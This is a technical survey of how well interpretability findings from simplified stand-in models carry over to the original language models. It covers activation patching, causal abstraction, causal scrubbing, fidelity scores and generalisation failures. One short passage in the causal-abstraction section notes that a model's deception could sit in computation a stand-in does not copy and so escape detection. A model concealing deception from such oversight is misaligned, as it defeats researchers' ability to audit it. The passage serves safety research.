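# Transferring mechanistic findings from simplified stand-in models to the originals

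## Why researchers study altered models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, including what its internal quantities represent and which steps turn one into the next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. The internal computations of language models are very hard to interpret, so researchers often work out the mechanism in a stand-in model instead of the original model they want to understand. To make a stand-in, they remove a step that complicates the analysis, hold part of the computation fixed, replace dense layers with sparser ones, or train a smaller network from scratch. A finding about the stand-in transfers if it is also true of the original.

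### How a transformer computes

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four of them in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is the residual stream. With h for the stream at one position, a single layer does the following:

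h (after the layer) = h (before it) + attention output + MLP output

The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through it. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are converted into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token, and the model runs again with that token appended.

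Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. First, it determines where to read. It computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one, then compares the query with the keys to produce weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. Second, it determines what to copy. It passes the vector at each position through a fixed matrix, mixes the results according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. Once the pattern is known, the rest of the head is linear, so contributions from different sources add up and doubling an input doubles its effect.

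The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the values of its neurons, which typically number four times the stream's dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function that suppresses most negative numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had made the least progress on them as of 2021.

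Layer normalisation (LN) comes before each of these reading steps. It subtracts the vector's own mean μ, divides by the vector's own standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Engineers include layer normalisation because it stabilises training. Most of its formula doesn't complicate analysis, because researchers can multiply the subtraction, scale and shift into the neighbouring matrices. They cannot do this with the division by σ, because σ changes with every input.

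### What makes the original hard to read

The value of σ depends on everything that earlier components have written to the residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that LN thereby makes each component affect almost every component after it. In an invented example, a head writes 3 units in the direction that favours "Paris", and σ at the final LN is 2, so 1.5 units reach the output. If an unrelated MLP layer also writes something large enough to raise σ to 6, only 0.5 units reach the output, although the head did exactly what it did before. The head's contribution to the output therefore cannot be determined from the head alone.

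The other nonlinear steps cause similar problems. Attention weights must sum to one, so when the weight on one position rises, the total weight on the others falls. In an MLP layer, two inputs together can activate a neuron that neither would activate alone. Each of these steps is easy to write down, but their combined effect is hard to trace through a model like GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a part. Some neurons in vision models, the obvious candidates, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head, but neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore moved to features, which are directions or units in the network that respond to a recognisable property of the input. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, strengthening or suppressing a feature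 should also change the behaviour that goes with it.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When they were rare, it stored extra features along overlapping directions, which caused some interference.

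*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that can be checked by hand. Three features are represented in a plane by arrows of length one, at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, reading along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves t, 0 and 0, which recovers all three feature values exactly from two dimensions. But if all three features are present equally, the arrows cancel, and the input can't be distinguished from an empty one. The scheme works only because features rarely occur together, and each axis of the plane carries a mixture of several features.

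Such mixtures can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that two features stored at right angles, with no overlap, will also produce two polysemantic neurons if the pair is rotated by 45 degrees. Neurons are also more useful than their reputation suggests. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, ranked plain neurons behind trained sparse features as building blocks for a readable copy of a model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and then added a small trained linear correction to the output of a pruned set of neurons. With the correction, the neurons matched the original's predictions better than the sparse features did, so they evidently held much of what mattered for those predictions. They still reconstructed the layer's internal output less accurately than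 the sparse features did.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. The simplest way to look for one is ablation, which means switching off a component and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers either set the component's output to zero or fix it at its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

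Ablation is a blunt tool, however. While a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its internal vectors carry the facts that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that a place name should follow. Wiping a vector destroys all of this at once. Activation patching changes one fact and keeps the rest, by copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. A patch goes like this:

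1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal vectors. The model's answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The answer is "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the vector at one layer and one position with the vector saved from the first run.
4. See whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate a patch of this kind with the vector at the token "Tower" in layer 20. Applying the unembedding to that vector ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying the vector into the same layer of the Colosseum run changes the answer to "Paris". So the vector carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the later layers used it. The experiment doesn't show how the model determines that a city should come next, because both prompts call for a city.

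The direction of a patch also matters. Copying a value from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying a spoiled value into a working run tests whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce a behaviour alone, spoiling one has no effect, and a researcher who tried only that would miss both. Real models contain such redundancy. Some heads have little effect until another head is ablated, and then take over its function. In one case the replacements compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked far less important than it was. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that results are sensitive to details of the method, including the corrupted prompt and the measure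 of success. These difficulties arise in interpreting any model, altered or not, so a researcher also faces them when checking a claim from a stand-in against the original.

### The kinds of stand-in

Each common stand-in removes one or more of these obstacles. Baroni and colleagues remove LN from OpenAI's older GPT-2 models by fine-tuning (brief further training). Elhage and colleagues, in their 2021 work on transformer circuits, record a model's attention patterns and replay them as constants. Ameisen and colleagues do the same for a single prompt, but also hold LN's divisor fixed and replace the MLP layers with sparse features. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, compress the vectors that attention heads compare. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*,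 train new models in which nearly every weight is zero. The oldest approach is to train a very small transformer, as Elhage and colleagues did with models that had at most two layers and no MLPs.

| Stand-in | What changes | What becomes easier to read | Do the original's weights survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN removed by fine-tuning | A fixed number replaces σ, and the model trains a little longer to adapt | Each component's direct contribution to the output, which is now a plain sum | Yes, but fine-tuning shifts them |
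| Attention frozen on one prompt | Recorded attention patterns replace freshly computed ones | What each position passes on to others | Yes, but the result holds for one prompt at a time |
| MLPs replaced by sparse features | A separately trained network imitates the MLP layers, with few units active at once | Which recognisable properties the model uses, and how one leads to another | Attention weights do, MLP weights do not |
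| Internal representations compressed | Queries and keys lose most of their dimensions or snap to a few typical values, or each head reads from a single position | What an attention head is searching for | Yes, but they work on coarser inputs |
| Weight-sparse model | Training starts afresh, with nearly all weights fixed at zero | Whole circuits, down to single connections | No |
| Small model trained from scratch | Fewer layers, often no MLPs | The complete computation, straight from the weights | No |

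Weight-sparse models are easier to interpret than dense ones, but Gao and colleagues say they are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. People will therefore deploy dense models, and studying a sparse stand-in helps someone worried about a dense model only if the findings also hold for the dense model.

The last column of the table roughly indicates how much evidence is needed to transfer a finding to the original. If the stand-in keeps the original's weights, a claim about its fifth head in layer nine at least refers to a component the original also has. If the stand-in was trained from scratch, researchers must first find out which part of the original, if any, does the same work. But a stand-in can keep every weight and still behave differently. With frozen attention, for example, it cannot respond to a change by attending somewhere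 else, as the original would. Baroni and colleagues say their LN-free models have similar internals to the originals but still advise caution in using them as proxies. Gao and colleagues warn that if researchers instead keep the original and describe it in new units, the resulting circuits may partly reflect the choice of units.

### What a researcher may want to carry back

An explanation drawn from a replacement is first of all an explanation of the replacement, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the problem. How much it says about the original depends on the claim. Suppose that a stand-in completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and that a researcher has worked out how. Five claims about the original are then on offer, from weak to strong:

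1. Same output. The original also answers "Rome".
2. Same features. The original also has a direction that responds to landmarks in Rome.
3. Same role for a component. The head that carries the city from "Colosseum" to the end of the prompt in the stand-in does that job in the original.
4. Same connections. In the original, too, that head gets the city from the particular MLP layer that supplied it in the stand-in.
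5. Same algorithm. The original finds the city at the landmark's position, moves it to the end and outputs it, and does so for landmarks that nobody has tested.

The claims are ordered by ambition, but a higher claim does not always imply the lower ones. For example, two networks can run the same algorithm on differently arranged parts. This is the closest match we could hope for between a two-layer model and a 96-layer one. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about their six-level scale for claims about features, whose levels mark how much evidence a claim needs and do not form a chain of implications.

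The weaker claims are much easier to test, but treating them as evidence for the stronger ones is risky. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this risk across eleven separately trained models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They asked each model the same yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time to see which sentences its answer depended on. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, compared with 45 per cent for the effects of deleting sentences. Some of the agreement in confidence arose simply because both models answered correctly, and among questions that both got right, the deletion effects could even agree more closely than the confidence did.

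The internal comparison is more troubling for anyone who hopes to infer a model's mechanisms from a stand-in. Among the open models, the attention each sentence received was nearly the same from one model to the next, with a median of 90 per cent of the variation shared. Yet one model's attention accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how another's answers changed when sentences were removed. An attention pattern can therefore recur across models and still be almost no help in identifying what their answers depend on.

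Altered copies are closer to their originals than a Llama model is to a Gemini one, so they may be better stand-ins. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, even though they correct it to reproduce every internal activation of the original on a given prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests judging a simplified model by the causal questions about its target that it is meant to help answer. By that standard, a stand-in can be good enough for the second claim on the list and useless for the fourth. The question for each kind of stand-in is therefore which of the five claims hold in the original, and what experiment could show it.

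## When two models count as using the same mechanism

Two models can give the same answer to every question and still work it out differently. To test the strongest of the five claims, that stand-in and original use the same algorithm, researchers have to reach inside both. Suppose that one program computes a + b + c as (a + b) + c and another computes it as a + (b + c). No list of sums will ever tell them apart, but halfway through they hold different numbers. Run both on a source input, (4, 5, 9), and save the intermediate value. Then run both on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and overwrite the intermediate value with the saved one:

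| Program | Sum for the base | Sum for the source | Intermediate value saved from the source | Base run after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c | 6 | 18 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a + (b + c) | 6 | 18 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

If nobody knows in which order a network adds three numbers, a researcher can make this swap where the intermediate sum seems to be stored and see whether the output is 12 or 15. The choice of inputs matters because, with (4, 5, 6) as the source, both programs would output 12 after the swap and the experiment could not distinguish them.

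The swap is an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as the activation patching in the previous section, but the researcher also makes the swap in a second model and uses that model's output to predict the first model's output.

### Causal abstraction

The test is based on causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the other variables. Both a network and a short algorithm fit this definition. An intervention replaces the equations of some variables with constants and leaves the other equations unchanged.

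Take a detailed model L, a simpler model H, and a map τ that translates states of L into states of H. For an intervention i on L, let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on H. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition as:

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

Changing L, running it and translating the result must give the same result as making the matching change in H and running H. This condition must hold for every intervention that the map covers. With no intervention, the condition only requires that the two models match.

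*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the condition doesn't specify where in L each variable of H is located. A claim about a particular component needs the stronger notion of a constructive abstraction, in which each variable of H corresponds to a group of variables in L and no two groups overlap. L may contain variables that correspond to nothing in H.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a test from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, does the same for the second pair, and then compares the two results. In a small network they built by hand, two neurons hold the first result. One outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the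 same for x₂ − x₁, so their outputs are equal exactly when the objects match. The variable "first pair matches" corresponds to both neurons together, so a researcher who swapped only one would not be swapping the result.

In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues found no set of neurons that corresponded to the verdicts in a network that had learned this task. They did find the verdicts after rotating the space that the neurons span, much as one would undo the 45-degree rotation in the earlier example of polysemantic neurons. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation until swaps in the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

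In most of this work, H is an algorithm that a person wrote. Barez and colleagues suggest using an interpretable stand-in as H instead, with its features as the variables and the original model as L. The same comparison could also guide the training of stand-ins. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) is a precedent, since it trains a network to agree with a chosen algorithm under interchange interventions. Barez and colleagues would also like a theorem that limits how far the internal steps of the stand-in and the original can differ once their outputs agree to a given accuracy.

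Their concern is safety. Suppose researchers search a stand-in for circuits that produce deception and find none. That result applies only to the stand-in. The original may compute the same outputs in another way, and the deception may be in the part that the stand-in failed to copy. Interchange interventions help little here, because they start from the stand-in's variables.

### Causal scrubbing

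Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is stricter because it also tests what an explanation leaves out. If an explanation of a network is correct, many changes to the network's internal values should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes all of those changes at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Suppose the explanation of an adding network is that one site holds a + b, another holds c, and nothing else matters. On the input (1, 2, 3), a researcher could scrub the network like this:

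1. Overwrite the first site with its value from (0, 3, 8), where a + b is also 3.
2. Overwrite the second site with its value from (7, 7, 3), where c is also 3.
3. Overwrite everything else with values from an unrelated input, such as (9, 4, 1).

If the explanation is right, the network still outputs 6. If the first site instead holds only *a*, or if some other part of the network adds a correction, the output will usually change. An ordinary interchange intervention could miss the correction because it leaves everything outside the swapped site unchanged.

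This standard is demanding for stand-ins because "everything else" includes everything in the original that the stand-in fails to reproduce, and the researcher has to show that all of it can be scrambled without harm.

### Several explanations can pass

None of these tests guarantees that only one explanation will pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, for example "a or b, but not both a and b", or "a without b, or b without a". We therefore can't tell which gates the network uses, or where, just from knowing that it computes XOR.

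A search that started with circuits found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each part had on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. A second search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different ways. Most of these explanations contradict one another about what the network computes or where.

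Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one in the circuit search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which gives some hope for language models because they have to use the same weights for many tasks. But the improvement levelled off after four gates.

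These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in large language models, but they think anyone who believes this should explain why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They see more promise in applying causal abstraction in full. Interchange intervention accuracy is only a partial version of causal abstraction, because a researcher using it can ignore parts of the network without showing that they are irrelevant.

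### How much freedom the map should have

A second source of false matches is the map between the two models. Rotations are a modest kind of map, and there is growing evidence that some networks store information in ways that no rotation will disentangle. The natural response is to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on flexibility the test becomes empty: any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes that:

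- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so that no information about the input is lost;
- at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations at a layer still identify the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input and compute what the algorithm would do with it. And if each output has some activation that produces it, the map can always write in one that leads to the right answer. The apparent match then comes almost entirely from the map rather than from how the network computes.

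Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. They used indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which a model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". With a flexible map, they matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models from Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes, with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. These models still had random weights and couldn't do the task, so they could not have been solving it with that algorithm.

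Linear maps did much better. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, a linear map came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. That looks like evidence that linear maps track something real, an intuition the researchers share but say they cannot justify formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may do part of the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (2026) confirms this worry with cases in which linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. More flexible maps made such errors more likely. In one test, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

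Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that it makes causal abstraction useless. They argue that even a contrived map describes a real way to control the network, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But such a match lacks explanatory value, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the map. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. Their flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. A match that holds on new inputs is better evidence than a perfect score on familiar ones, although it isn't necessarily unique.

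Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique to be good enough, as long as it predicts and controls behaviour. For stand-ins, this holds if the goal is to steer the original and the explanation gives the right predictions under steering. But an explanation that is one of 45,543 incompatible candidates cannot establish whether a certain circuit exists in the original.

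False matches are less likely when a stand-in keeps the original's weights, because researchers can fix the map between the two models in advance without training anything. When a stand-in is trained from scratch, they have to search for a map, and false matches come from that search.

### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing among explanations by testing whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, so each variant should still use its parent's algorithm. They then check whether a variant's internal vectors are closer to those of its parent or to those of the other model, measuring closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of vectors into the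 other. The score is 1 if the variants are no closer to their parents than to the other model, and 0 if they are always closer to their parents.

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of each transformer. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting ones, so the score also detects similarity between different algorithms of the same broad type.

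Sun and Toneva then tested IOI in real language models, where earlier studies had found one circuit across the Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. On this task, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched the one with 160 million. A researcher would want to know this before studying the small model in place of the large one. However, to make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components lay outside the IOI circuit, and they relied on earlier analyses of the models for this. For a large model that nobody has analysed, a researcher would have to do some of that work first, which reduces the benefit of studying the small model instead.

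### How much agreement is enough

Real stand-ins never match their originals perfectly, so researchers report a score, usually an average over a few thousand swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that such a score means little until its author says which inputs and which interventions it averages over. With both stated, the fidelity of a stand-in is:

fidelity = 1 − average disagreement between original and stand-in after matching interventions

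Asiaee adds a confidence interval that stays valid no matter how often researchers check the results or when they stop. People watch such experiments as they run, and stopping at a favourable moment inflates the score.

The most useful result concerns the choice of interventions. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and made stand-ins by reducing its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. Each test swapped some of the remaining units' values between two images, in both the network and the stand-in, and compared their answers. The table shows the fidelity of three stand-ins with 256 units when each unit had a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of being swapped:

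| How the stand-in was made | 10 per cent swapped | 50 per cent swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose values vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A stand-in can thus score 99 per cent or 69 per cent for faithfulness, depending on how harsh the test is. The bottom row shows that throwing away half the units at random still gives 95 per cent under gentle swaps, so a high score may reflect a mild test more than a faithful stand-in. Under the harsher swaps, Asiaee could not certify even 90 per cent for any of the reduced networks.

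The method also works on language models. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee took proposed IOI circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads, copied the heads' values from a normal run into a corrupted one, and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. The average was 96 per cent for the smallest circuit and 97 per cent for the largest. With better statistics, about 360 runs were enough to certify a score of at least 95 per cent for the 13-head circuit. But the scores for the 3-head and 13-head circuits are too close to establish which circuit is the right account of the mechanism. Asiaee notes that the intervals show how precisely the chosen score has been measured, and that whether the stand-in captures the real causal structure is a separate problem.

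### Proving something about the original

An average can also hide rare failures. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a harder test, requiring an explanation to support a mathematical proof about the original model. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time. They use a simple mechanism in which the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

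Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove its accuracy without anyone understanding it. Gross and colleagues could check far fewer cases by using an explanation of how the model works. They assumed that anything the explanation didn't cover took the worst possible value, whereas causal scrubbing would have used a random one. This gave them a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the actual trained model.

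| Proof | Approximate computing operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores to little more than that size effect | 2²² | 67.5% |

The shorter proofs rely more on simplified versions of the model, and their guarantees weaken as the simplifications depart further from what the model does. Gross and colleagues also compared models under the same type of proof. Some proofs treat the table of attention scores as if only a number's size mattered. This is nearly true of every model, and the models it described best tended to get stronger guarantees.

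A weak guarantee shows how much the unexplained remainder could matter in the worst case, not that the explanation is wrong. The models still score 99.92 per cent, while the same simplification of the attention scores gives a guarantee of 67.5 or 28.4 per cent depending on how tightly the proof limits the leftover error. Even a small remainder can matter a great deal in the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention scores one at a time, each error was minor, but the worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the true error and made the guarantee worthless. This happened within a single attention head. A stand-in that replaces every MLP layer of a large language model introduces an error at each layer, and nobody knows how to rule out that these errors add up.

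## Comparing outputs on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The easiest way to test a stand-in is to run it and the original on the same inputs and check whether their outputs agree. Researchers can do this without understanding how either model works or finding matching parts inside them. How much they can learn from the result depends on how they measure agreement and which inputs they choose.

### Equal scores, different answers

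Two models can both get 80 per cent of the questions right but miss different ones, so comparing accuracy is not enough. Much of the evidence comes from engineers who compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for example by storing the weights less precisely. Dutta, Kwatra and Krishnan (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression turns some right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right, so accuracy barely changes. They call these changes flips. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their baselines, covering models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

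A better comparison goes token by token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of them. Original and copy always read the same preceding text, so an early difference in output could not change what they read later. Felicio counted how often their top choices for the next token differed. This rate was close to the total variation between the two models' probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation is half the sum of the differences in probability over all tokens. For example, if the original gives "Rome" 70 per cent and "Paris" 30 per cent, and the copy gives them 55 and 45, the total variation is 15 per cent.

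Most reports on compressed models give a different measure, the KL divergence. For the same KL value, the number of changed choices varied fourfold across models and kinds of text. A low KL on encyclopaedia articles is therefore a poor guide to how many choices will change on computer code.

### Brackets nested in new ways

Friedman and colleagues asked whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on unfamiliar ones. Their main task uses Dyck languages, which consist of properly nested brackets such as ([]{}). The model reads a string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 200,000 strings, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They scored only predictions of closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners.

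A known hand-written algorithm solves the task with two attention layers, and the trained models seem to have learned something similar:

1. The first head works out the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.
2. The second head finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, and the model predicts its partner.

After `([]{}`, the depth is 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so if a bracket closes next, it must be round.

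Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Projection.** They collected the head's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, found the directions along which these vectors varied most, and discarded everything outside the top few. The full vectors have 32 dimensions.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the same keys and queries into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
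- **One-hot attention.** They gave all of the head's attention to the position with the highest score. This simplification doesn't depend on any sample of data.

They then compared each simplified model with its original on strings that differed from the training data to varying degrees:

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Match after projection or clustering | Match with one-hot attention |
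|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, new choice of bracket types | 100% | Close | Close |
| New pattern, familiar depth | Nearly 100% | Worse | Close |
| Nested deeper than in training | About 75% | Worse | Worse, because the stand-in does slightly better than the original |

With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often made a different prediction. The agreement on familiar patterns therefore doesn't show that the head needs only four dimensions. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly at some depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

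One-hot attention had the opposite fault because it did better than the original on very deep strings. In those strings, the original often gave its highest attention score to the right bracket but also spread attention over others, which made the prediction wrong. Sending all the attention to one position removed that interference. A researcher would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting by studying the one-hot version, and underestimate how well it handles new patterns by studying the projected version. So a simplified model's performance is not a reliable lower or upper bound on the original's.

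### Why the simplified models fail

Projection keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, but a direction can vary little and still matter. In an invented example, keys and queries have two components. The first is 10 or −10 depending on whether the depth is even or odd. The second is 1 or −1 and separates depth 2 from depth 4. Dropping the second component preserves 99 per cent of the variation. Now take a query at depth 2, and suppose the head has to choose between an opening bracket at depth 2 and one at depth 4:

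| | Score for depth 2 | Score for depth 4 | Attention to depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 | 10 × 10 − 1 × 1 = 99 | 88% |
| First component only | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Dropping the second component does no harm on familiar strings if the two brackets never compete in them. It matters only on new kinds of strings where they do.

The errors that Friedman and colleagues found fit this account. One of the strongest directions in the trained head separates odd depths from even ones. On short strings with new patterns, the simplified head was usually off by an even number of positions, so it had kept the distinction between odd and even but lost some finer information about depth.

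The data used to fit the simplification may be part of the problem. Friedman and colleagues think including deeper strings might help, since the original model may represent them along directions it hardly uses for shallow ones. But they doubt this would always be enough. How strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature was in training and how hard it is to compute, so a network can represent an important feature weakly even in a sample that contains it.

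### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained four-layer models with four attention heads per layer on Java functions, then tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unfamiliar languages.

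The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which can often be predicted from nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. For these repeated names, cutting one head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as low as 61 per cent on an unfamiliar language. The head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well this copying works in languages the model had never seen.

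Java functions with deeper nesting produced no gap, perhaps because the surrounding code helps to predict which brackets people choose. Friedman and colleagues also trained a model to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplifying its heads caused no extra disagreement on new combinations with the verb "jump", which training had shown only on its own, and a little on longer sequences. An earlier study found that models that handle the new verb correctly store it close to the familiar verbs, which would explain why a simplification fitted to familiar verbs also works for "jump".

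The experiments used small models on narrow tasks and simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

### Evidence from larger models

*Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that keys in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B, vary mostly along a small number of directions, so the same kind of compression looks possible at that scale. But it measured this on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the bracket experiments show that a compression that loses little on familiar text can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

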